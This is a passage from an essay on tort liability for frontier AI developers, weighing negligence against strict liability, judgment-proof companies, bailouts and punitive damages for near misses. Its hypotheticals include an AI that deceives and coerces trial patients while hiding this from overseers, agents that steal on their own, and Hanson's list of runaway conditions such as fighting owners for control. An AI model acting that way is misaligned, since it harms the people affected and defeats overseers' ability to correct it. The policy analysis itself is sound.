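Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless, as with the drug in *Lance v. Wyeth*. A lawyer can describe a release as too much of a risky activity or as carelessness in the business of releasing models, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. He also cites Lord Reid in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". The club won because the risk was very small. Ramakrishnan thinks courts tolerate unnecessary drives because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, and that no similar custom excuses the release of a model that might steal from strangers. Judges usually tell jurors only to decide what a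 reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning the economists' distinction between care and activity.

Ramakrishnan is right that courts can find the release of an AI system negligent. Weil predicts that they usually won't, and a passage Ramakrishnan quotes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, gives that prediction some support. Under that passage, when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent, judges may consider the wider social effects in deciding whether the manufacturer had a duty at all. A judge who worried about holding back a whole industry could end the case by finding no duty.

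If developers pay only when they are at fault, one could profit from a release that is expected to do more harm than good, as these invented figures show. A developer expects to earn $1 billion from a new agent, which will also be worth $500 million to people who pay the developer nothing. The developer has taken every established precaution, but there is still a 10 percent chance of a malfunction that does $20 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $2 billion, so on average the release leaves society $500 million worse off. If a court will consider only whether the developer took established precautions, the developer expects to pay nothing and releases the agent. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $1 billion, so it doesn't release the agent.

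A negligence rule would also stop this release if the developer thought a jury was more than 50 percent likely to make it pay. But the jury would have to weigh $1.5 billion of benefits against $2 billion of expected harm. These figures would be rough estimates, and each side's experts would offer different ones. The jury would find it much easier to condemn a release with $20 billion of expected harm. A negligence rule is therefore most likely to fail when a release does somewhat more harm than good, or when the developer knows of a danger that outsiders find hard to see.

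### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Strict liability can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose another developer has a model that finds and repairs flaws in software, and expects to earn $2 billion from it. People who use the repaired software without paying the developer will gain $6 billion. Criminals will also use the model to find flaws, doing an expected $3 billion of harm despite sensible safeguards. Society gains $5 billion on average if the developer releases the model, but under strict liability the developer expects to lose $1 billion, so it cancels the release.

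| | Agent | Software-repair model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before damages | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Benefits to people who don't pay the developer | $0.5 billion | $6 billion |
| Expected harm after sensible precautions | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Net value to society | −$0.5 billion | +$5 billion |
| Developer's expected profit under strict liability | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
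| Developer's expected profit under negligence, if courts look only at precautions | +$1 billion | +$2 billion |

With these figures, strict liability blocks both releases and the narrow form of negligence allows both. Let b be the developer's profit before damages, e the benefits to people who don't pay the developer, and h the expected harm that remains after sensible precautions. A release is worthwhile if b + e is greater than h. Under strict liability, the developer releases the model only if b is greater than h, so strict liability blocks a worthwhile release whenever h lies between b and b + e. A court that looks only at precautions allows every release that isn't worthwhile. A jury that judged the release itself would apply the right test, but it would have to estimate all three quantities.

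Developers decide what a model will do more often than they decide whether to release it. Ramakrishnan imagines a coding tutor so good that it teaches a beginner enough to break into a crypto wallet. If developers were strictly liable for every misuse, the tutor's developer would have to pay for the theft because its model had taught someone to code. That developer could make the model refuse many harmless students. He expects models to refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine too, because the developer would pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm but would earn little from the people the answers helped. A developer might also stop selling to consumers, some of whom are mentally ill, and serve only businesses. The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for specialized ones because their developers have far more uses to foresee.

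Weil answers that governments should reward these benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. In the software example, any subsidy of more than $1 billion would make the release profitable. Steven Shavell has also argued that strict liability with subsidies is better in principle than negligence.

Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because a developer could take the money and still disable any ability that might get it sued. Suppose the developer can switch off the model's ability to find flaws. The rest of the model earns $1.5 billion, harms nobody and does nothing for outsiders. If the government gives the developer $5 billion for releasing the model in any form, the developer expects to make $4 billion with the ability on and $6.5 billion with it off. It switches the ability off, and society loses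 $3.5 billion. To prevent this, the government would have to pay the developer more than $2.5 billion specifically to keep the ability on. It would need to know which abilities of each model help outsiders, and by how much. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create such a precise subsidy soon, and nobody has shown how one would work.

The loss is smaller if safeguards can block criminals without blocking everyone else. Weil contrasts AI with guns, because nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. If an AI developer can separate good uses from bad ones, strict liability will mostly push it to do so. In biology, a developer may be able to do this by giving dangerous abilities only to laboratories it has checked. It is harder in software, because a defender and an attacker may both ask the model to find the same flaw.

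Negligence liability can also make developers too cautious, so Ramakrishnan would have judges dismiss more weak claims early. This would protect useful models, but it would also give judges more chances to keep release decisions away from juries, as Weil fears.

### Is frontier AI like dynamite or a pet tiger?

In Noema, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, two activities for which courts already impose strict liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, but many people use one every day. A court could therefore find the activity uncommon or common, depending on whether it looked at training or use.

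*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI with electricity. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line causes a fire, but nobody sues it when a customer misuses electricity. This is a fair argument against making developers pay for every misuse. But an AI agent that steals on its own is more like the badly maintained line. And while a power company can't see what a customer does with the current, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can often recognize a dangerous request and refuse it.

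In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face a "perfect example" of why the law should treat advanced AI like blasting, which is subject to strict liability. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, concedes that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to risks of physical harm, not to data theft. The breach is also a poor example because strict liability makes the most difference when a company has done everything a court would ask, and a plaintiff could easily name precautions that OpenAI neglected. OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible.

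A legislature could limit strict liability to dangerous abilities, which would spare the coding tutor. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw the line cleanly. An AI model's ability to carry out a long cyberattack on a power grid by itself may count as abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, should count. He thinks a court could decide only by asking how much risk each ability adds and whether there was a good enough reason to release it, and courts already ask those questions under negligence law.

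The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, avoids much of this difficulty by making strict liability depend on the amount of harm. It would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over 12 months to reach these thresholds. Existing law would still govern smaller harms. Developers that released a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the advocacy group argues that victims "can't prove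 what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design and testing.

The bill's thresholds would protect the coding tutor's developer from strict liability for an ordinary theft. They might not protect the developer of the software-repair model, whose misuse could easily do more than $1 billion of damage in a year. A threshold can also produce odd results, since victims of a cyberattack that did $990 million of property damage would have to prove negligence, while victims of a slightly larger one would not. The bill would also apply strict liability to the harms a developer is least likely to be able to pay for, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a company better incentives when close to bankruptcy.

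### What strict liability would cost potential victims

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making developers pay for more injuries also costs the public money. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a customer's leg, and the customer's health insurance covers the $50,000 treatment. Under strict liability, the robot company's insurer would also pay for the injury. The company would raise its prices to cover its premiums, so customers would be paying for two insurance policies that cover the same injury.

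Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make AI safer, because victims may find negligence hard to prove. But he argues that the people it is meant to protect could still lose overall. If strict liability prevented $30 million of injuries a year but added $50 million to what they paid for insurance, they would be $20 million worse off.

Geistfeld's argument is strongest for everyday injuries to customers and weaker for mass harm. A hospital patient killed by a computer worm may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and so may not have paid its higher prices. Health insurance pays for treatment but does not compensate a family for a death. There is also less duplication if health insurers can recover their costs from the developer. The Future of Life Institute's bill would avoid most of the cost he worries about, because it leaves everyday injuries to existing law.

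In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue is more favorable to making companies pay even when they were not at fault. Logue thinks that, for some kinds of AI, this can deter harm better than negligence liability and spread losses more fairly. Logue would replace lawsuits over these harms with a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation, in which an agency awards benefits from a fixed schedule. This could make claims much cheaper to settle, but it would deter harm adequately only if companies' payments reflected the full harm they caused.

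### The facts that decide between the two rules

The choice matters most if a large risk remains after a developer has taken every precaution a court would recognize. If good testing and safeguards remove nearly all the danger, both rules encourage much the same care, and negligence has the advantage of not charging developers for useful releases. If experts cannot make a model safe by any known method, negligence may leave strangers bearing most of the remaining risk. Weil and Ramakrishnan both think that frontier AI poses serious risks that nobody fully understands, so they differ mainly over how courts will respond.

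How judges handle the first claims that a release was itself careless will therefore be important evidence. If judges send these claims to juries, and juries sometimes find for the victims, Weil's argument about activity levels is much weaker. If judges dismiss them whenever a developer followed industry practice, negligence has the gap he describes. A settlement would not show whether that gap exists.

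It also matters whether outsiders benefit from the same ability that causes the harm. The public gains nothing when someone steals a model that can design pathogens, so society would lose little by making the developer pay for every such theft. A model that finds software flaws may protect far more people than it harms, so strict liability for its harms could hurt the public. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule for all AI and would apply negligence, products liability or strict liability depending on the use and the type of harm.

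A mix of strict liability and negligence fits the arguments better than either rule alone. The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent does something that would be a serious crime for a human, or when a model escapes during a company's own tests, because the victims cannot see what went wrong and the developer controls the model and its testing. Strict liability would still discourage some useful agents, but a developer can reduce that effect by making them more reliable, without guessing what each customer intends. Ramakrishnan himself is open to strict products liability for egregious malfunctions of models that a company has sold or distributed. Negligence is better suited to the misuse of general abilities such as coding, because a court can consider the people those abilities help.

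## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay?

A court can order a developer to pay $200 billion, but victims cannot collect more than the developer owns. A developer with $5 billion loses everything whether it causes a $5 billion disaster or a $200 billion one. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell showed that such defendants tend to take too little care because they ignore the part of the harm they could never pay for.

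Weil said on AXRP that some AI disasters would be "practically non-compensable". These include extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, and smaller catastrophes that stop the courts from working. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company no extra reason to prevent either. If a disaster killed a million people but left the courts intact, the award would bankrupt the company, no plausible insurance policy would cover it, and most of the damages would go unpaid. The company would still have some reason to prevent such a disaster, because a lawsuit would cost its owners everything they had invested.

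### A ceiling on the company's losses

Let A be the value of the company's assets. Under strict liability, the company's expected cost is

x + p(x) × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. Once H is larger than A, the company behaves as if the disaster would do only A of harm.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that could cause $200 billion of harm but has only $5 billion in assets. The table shows what each safety regime would cost this developer and two richer companies on average, including the assets they might lose.

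| Safety regime | Remaining risk | Company with $5 billion | Company with $20 billion | Company with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $210 million | $510 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $220 million | $250 million |

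The company with $5 billion chooses the basic regime and runs ten times the optimal risk. A company would switch to the advanced regime at about $8 billion and to the comprehensive regime at about $37.5 billion. A company can therefore choose the best of these regimes even when it has less than a fifth of the money it would need to pay for the disaster.

But $37.5 billion is enough only because the comprehensive regime is cheap. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, halving the remaining one-in-a-thousand risk is worth another $800 million. A company with $37.5 billion would refuse to spend that much, because doing so would reduce its own expected loss by only about $19 million. It would need $1.6 trillion at stake before the spending paid for itself.

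The ceiling also means that a company gains nothing by making a disaster smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. Suppose the developer with $5 billion has adopted the basic regime and can spend another $1 million on an emergency shutdown system that would cut the harm from $200 billion to $20 billion. At a 1 percent risk of disaster, the system would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm. But a disaster of either size would take the developer's full $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to buy the system. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of AI development, developers with limited liability likewise ignore any damage above the most they can be made to pay.

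### Why negligence might still reward care

Ramakrishnan uses this problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a new model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion of property damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might keep its assets after a disaster if it had chosen the safer release and a jury decided it had taken reasonable care.

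The size of this incentive depends on how differently a jury would treat the two releases. Suppose the developer has $800 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $8 billion whichever release it chooses, so liability gives it no reason to choose the safer one. Now suppose a jury would be 90 percent likely to find the more dangerous release negligent and 60 percent likely to find the safer one negligent. Under negligence, the developer expects to lose $7.2 billion from the more dangerous release and $4.8 billion from the safer one, so it would give up as much as $2.4 billion in profit to choose the safer release. That incentive is much too small, because society would gain $40 billion from the safer choice.

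Ramakrishnan thinks the choice between negligence and strict liability would also affect arguments inside the company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the best testing practices offers some protection against ruin. Ramakrishnan says the counsel cannot make that argument under strict liability. This is true of precautions that would only make a disaster smaller but still ruinous. The counsel could still argue for precautions that make a disaster less likely, because they would also make the company less likely to lose its assets.

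The advantage of negligence over strict liability shrinks if jurors cannot reliably tell the two releases apart. After a trillion-dollar disaster, they might conclude that any company that caused it must have been careless. If they were 90 percent likely to find the developer negligent for the more dangerous release and 85 percent likely for the safer one, choosing the safer release would save the developer only $400 million. The incentive would be just as weak if the jury was very lenient and the chances were 10 percent and 5 percent. If courts always found the developer negligent, the negligence rule would create the same incentives as strict liability.

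Liability may fail to produce good precaution even when courts make no mistakes. Ramakrishnan says that in his example of three safety regimes, negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's view of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk. He is right about the advanced regime in some cases, but a company with only $5 billion to lose would not adopt the comprehensive regime under any liability rule. It would have to spend $200 million to avoid a loss that, if it did nothing about safety, would average $100 million.

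The company might adopt the advanced regime if a court accepted it as reasonable care. It would then pay $50 million for the regime and owe nothing after a disaster, whereas the basic regime would cost it $60 million on average. But on these figures, the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime. If the court applies the formula correctly, the company is negligent with either cheaper regime, so it chooses the basic one. This company would therefore take more care if the court mistakenly set the standard at the advanced regime.

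The company also has to believe that the court would punish it for choosing the basic regime. If it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a jury would excuse that choice, it will choose the basic regime, even if the advanced one would certainly protect it.

For a somewhat richer company, negligence works better than strict liability. If the court correctly requires the comprehensive regime, a company will adopt it once it has about $30 billion in assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. This assumes that victims of a careless company always win. If they often fail to prove causation, the company needs more assets before it will comply. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest for precautions that are cheap compared with the company's assets and that a jury can easily recognize, such as releasing a model to a few vetted customers before everyone else.

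### How much frontier developers have at stake

Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion claim. Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most liability coverage any company can buy from commercial insurers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have paid, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars.

It was less clear whether the startups could pay. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, and it probably did not have $20 billion in cash. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and had annualized revenue of about $2 billion. Either company might have raised the money from investors, unless the disaster had scared them off. Trout thought xAI was in a stronger position because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and controlled a large supercomputer.

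The largest of these companies have since grown so quickly that a $20 billion claim would no longer be a hard test of their ability to pay. *paper governing ungovernablefrontier* (2026), a blog essay, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion by April 2026. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, May 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying the company was worth $800 billion. On those figures, a $20 billion claim would equal eight months of Anthropic's revenue and 2.5 percent of its value.

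Ball used the $800 billion figure to argue that if a criminal used an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the company would be insolvent long before it had paid for all of it. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to prevent such catastrophes if prevention has real costs today. Ball had argued earlier, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that managers tend to ignore such extreme costs rather than invest in preventing them. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

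Baker agrees with Ball about the structure of the problem but finds "little incentive" too vague and tries to measure the gap. If the attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million. Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would already be bankrupt if it owed $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, and so puts its expected loss at $40 million. On those figures, the company bears 8 percent of the expected harm. If each dollar of safety spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the company will tolerate 12.5 times the optimal risk.

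Baker's figure of $40 million may be too low. If a $400 billion claim destroys the company, its shareholders lose the full $800 billion they thought it was worth, so their expected loss is $80 million. Deterrence depends on how much the owners lose, even if the victims collect far less than $400 billion. Some of that loss could happen without a lawsuit, because customers and investors might abandon the company after such an attack.

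Victims could struggle to turn a frontier developer's assets into cash. Much of a startup's value lies in its algorithms and its staff. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so many of them could leave as soon as the company was in trouble. A model that had just caused a catastrophe might have no buyers, and the government might forbid its sale. Data centers are easier to sell, but their price could fall sharply if the disaster reduced demand for AI.

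Victims cannot always collect from a subsidiary's parent company, even a large one. Limited liability protects a parent as it protects other shareholders, so the parent could put its most dangerous research into a subsidiary with few assets. To recover from the parent, victims would then have to show that it had itself been negligent or persuade a court to make a rare exception to limited liability.

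How much these limits matter depends on the size of the disaster. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. An $800 billion company might survive a $100 billion claim, and much of the damage would be lost income that courts do not usually make a negligent company pay for. Ball's cyberattack would have to do 50 times as much damage, or $5 trillion.

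Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 20 times Ball's figure for Anthropic's value. At $10 million per life, the company's value would cover 80,000 deaths. The largest developers could therefore pay for many terrible accidents, but not for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. Smaller developers would run out of money much sooner.

Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets was probably not the industry's main problem. That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion claim, but we can infer little from it about a disaster 100 times as large. Trout also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to pay for accidents, because the race for market share matters more to them. If so, the judgment-proof problem is less important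 than economists usually assume, but liability is also a weaker deterrent than its supporters hope, even for harms the companies could afford.

### Precaution paid for with the victims' money

A shortage of assets can also push a company toward more care. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that money spent on precaution is partly money that a bankrupt company's victims would otherwise have received. If a company with $5 billion spends $200 million on safety and the disaster happens anyway, it has only $4.8 billion left to lose. Its expected cost is therefore

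x + p(x)(A − x)

when the harm is larger than its assets. Each extra dollar of precaution costs the owners a full dollar if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so on average it costs them 1 − p(x) dollars. Bankruptcy works like a small subsidy for safety.

This subsidy can make the company spend more on precautions than is best for society, but only if the assets it has left after taking optimal precautions exceed (1 − p)H, where p is the remaining chance of an accident and H is the harm it would do. Suppose that after optimal precautions the company has $95 million left and a 10 percent chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. Then (1 − p)H is $90 million, so the company takes too much care.

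The effect is tiny for a rare and enormous disaster. In Ramakrishnan's example, it reduces the expected cost of the comprehensive regime from $205 million to $204.8 million, and the company still chooses the basic one. A company with $5 billion would take too much care against a $200 billion disaster only if the chance of disaster were above 97 percent. Beard's result is a good reason not to assume that every judgment-proof company is too careless, but it gives little reason to expect companies to take enough care against AI catastrophes.

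### Gambling for survival

A company close to failure has less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from a risky release. Say a startup will soon run out of money. If it tests its new model fully, it has a 20 percent chance of attracting enough customers to survive. If it releases the model at once, it has a 60 percent chance, but also a 5 percent risk of a disaster that does $200 billion of harm and destroys the company. The company will be worth $20 billion if it survives and nothing if it fails.

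The careful release is worth $4 billion on average to the company's owners. The hasty release is worth $11.4 billion, because it has a 60 percent chance of success and a 95 percent chance of avoiding the disaster. The owners choose the hasty release, which is worth $7.4 billion more to them but exposes strangers to $10 billion of expected harm. A company rich enough to pay for the disaster would count that $10 billion as its own cost. The hasty release would then be worth only $1.4 billion to it, so it would finish the tests.

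Trout thinks several frontier startups face this kind of pressure despite their high valuations. They spend far more than they earn, and investors may abandon one that falls behind its rivals or misses its promised growth. It might then have to close or sell itself to owners who want to grow even faster. Its managers probably see losing the race as a more immediate threat to its survival than a rare disaster. The pressure will have eased for any company whose revenue has grown as quickly as Anthropic's, but it could return if investors lost confidence in the industry.

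*After the AI Crash* (2026) describes companies as investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. If the expected revenue doesn't arrive, their share prices could fall steeply, which could make developers more desperate and leave them with less to lose. Debt would make the problem worse, because lenders bear much of the loss in a disaster. A company with $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of loans has only $10 billion of its owners' money at stake. Lenders might respond by demanding better safety practices or higher interest, but only if they understand the risk.

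Lawsuits over earlier accidents can also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent new ones. If a developer worth $100 billion already expects to pay $90 billion for one disaster, it has only $10 billion left to lose in another. The prospect of the first claim may have made the company more careful beforehand, but once it owes the money, its owners have less reason to prevent a second disaster. A bankruptcy court can supervise the company's spending, though judges and creditors may also want to keep selling a profitable but dangerous model to pay the first victims.

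### Bailouts

A government might rescue a developer after a disaster if banks, hospitals or the military depended on its models. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster. Trout calls this charity hazard. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion thinks there is a 50 percent chance that, after a $5 trillion disaster, the government would pay the claims and leave its shareholders untouched. The possibility of rescue cuts the developer's expected loss from $800 billion to $400 billion, or from 16 percent of the harm to 8 percent.

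Paying the victims from public funds does not have to weaken deterrence. If the company's owners have already lost everything, compensating the victims further does not change the owners' loss. Deterrence weakens when public funds protect the shareholders, lenders and managers who profited from the risk.

A government can also keep an important service running without protecting its owners. When the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80 percent of the company, so the existing shareholders lost most of their stake. *After the AI Crash* recommends that Congress turn data centers stranded by a financial crash into a public cloud. After an AI disaster, a government could similarly take over the computers that hospitals needed and let the developer fail.

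A policy of wiping out shareholders deters a company only if the company believes in advance that the government will carry it out. A government may promise that shareholders will lose everything, then find during an emergency that it needs the developer's staff to repair the damage and that they will stay only if their shares keep some value. The promise becomes less believable as the economy depends more on one developer, so a company can weaken the threat of liability by becoming too important to close.

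## Can punitive damages for smaller accidents deter a catastrophe?

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay for a smaller accident. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that when a smaller accident happens, courts charge the developer punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. American courts now award punitive damages mainly to punish outrageous behavior. The proposal extends an older argument that punitive damages should make up for the harm that injurers never pay for.

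### The multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a company pays in only one case in four, it should pay four times the harm in that case. A quarter of that sum compensates the victim and the rest is punitive. On average, the company then pays for exactly the harm it does.

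*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) gives the example of a firm with a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm can alter its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million, which prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the firm expects to pay for only one leak in four, the alteration saves it just $2,500, so it would refuse to spend $5,000 on it. If the court multiplies damages by four, the firm saves the full $10,000.

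A smaller multiplier, or none, may be enough. Craswell points out that firms that behave worse are often more likely to have to pay damages. Better behavior then reduces both the damages and the chance of paying them.

This reasoning applies whether or not the injurer behaved outrageously. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) therefore proposes awarding punitive damages whenever injurers might escape liability, and only then.

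A damages multiplier makes the accidents that lead to payment cover the cost of those that don't. Weil applies this idea by making the damages for a smaller accident, which victims could collect in full, also cover a related catastrophe, for which they never could. Multiplying the damages for the catastrophe itself would achieve nothing, because a developer with $5 billion already cannot pay for $200 billion of harm.

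### Paying for the catastrophe in a near miss

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. This is a near miss, meaning an accident whose damages the company can pay but which shows that a much larger disaster was possible. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

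Suppose the jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would have the developer pay each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

The size of the award should also depend on how likely the near miss was. On AXRP, Weil mentioned a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, those deaths would amount to $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident. The developer will face a lawsuit over that accident only one time in ten, so punitive damages must be $10 billion to cost it $1 billion on average.

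Without punitive damages, a developer with $50 billion in assets would expect to lose about $15 million: $10 million from the accident and $5 million from the catastrophe, which would take all its assets. It would not spend $300 million to halve both risks. With punitive damages of $10 billion for the accident, halving the risks would reduce its expected losses by more than $500 million, so it would spend the $300 million.

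Weil's clinical trial figures don't adjust for the probability of the smaller accident. If that accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm from the catastrophe. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full expected harm.

### Weil's formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

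S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, as a reasonable person in the developer's position would have estimated it when training or deploying the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm from accidents that the developer could pay for. In the example above, N is $1 billion, CP is $100 million for all the victims together, and CT is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. CP/CT is 10, which gives the $10 billion award. Weil elsewhere describes CT as the harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CP/CT would be 1 and the award only $1 billion, so the first definition gives the right incentive.

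The last part of the formula measures how closely the two risks are linked. EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, or how much precautions against the injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If those precautions reduce the catastrophic risk by 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the accidents the developer could pay for.

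Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing each of two kinds of $100 million accident. In the first, it deceives its overseers, and EP is 1. In the second, it misreads medical records, and EP is 0.2. CT is now $20 million and EA is 0.6.

| | Deceiving overseers | Misreading records |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages if both links were equally strong | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| EP/EA | 1.67 | 0.33 |
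| Punitive damages under the formula | $8.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected punitive damages | $833 million | $167 million |

The weaker link cuts the award for misread records from $5 billion to $1.7 billion, and the expected payments still total $1 billion. The developer therefore has more reason to work on preventing deception than on preventing misread records.

EP/EA compares one accident with the average, so if only one kind of accident is possible, the ratio is always 1, however weak that accident's link to the catastrophe. This is reasonable if juries can measure N well, because the developer can then lower the damages it would owe by reducing the catastrophic risk directly. If they cannot, the developer would save money mainly by preventing the accident, which may do little to lower that risk.

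### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for near misses in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control. Hanson expects many failed or partial versions of this scenario for each one that ends in disaster. He would require developers to pay

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ,

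where H is the harm to the victims and legislators choose M and F. The exponent n counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The AI system might have been improving itself, acting as an agent, able to do a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing other people's property. The eighth condition is that its owners monitored it negligently.

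Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. For an accident that did $10 million of harm, the developer would owe $540 million if the accident met three of the conditions and $14.6 billion if it met six.

A jury using Hanson's formula never has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Hanson prefers policies that work tolerably well whether that chance is high or low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said he could see the rule helping if every country enforced it.

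Weil objected on AXRP that the formula is arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and some of them are matters of degree, so juries would still need judgment. His own formula aims directly at the expected harm but uses quantities that are much harder to estimate. He would welcome a simpler approximation if researchers could find a good one, and a legislature could write it into law.

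### Constitutional limits

Punitive damages are rare. In 1996, plaintiffs in 45 large American counties received them in 4.5 percent of the trials they won, according to a survey cited in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2003). A plaintiff generally has to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks will be impossible in most cases of harm from AI. He wants states to drop that requirement, which their legislatures could do.

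The US Constitution protects defendants from grossly excessive punitive damages, and a legislature cannot override that protection. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold an Alabama doctor a repainted car as new. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and the Alabama Supreme Court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court struck down the award and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the fines for similar misconduct.

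*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more important. State Farm, an insurer, had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against the Campbells, and their lawyer asked a Utah jury to punish it for its practices across the country. The Utah Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court found this excessive and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. It added that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount.

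The $10 billion award in the example above is 100 times the compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, punitive damages would be at most $900 million, which would cost the developer $90 million on average, or 9 percent of the expected harm from the catastrophe. At one to one, the average cost would be at most 1 percent of that harm.

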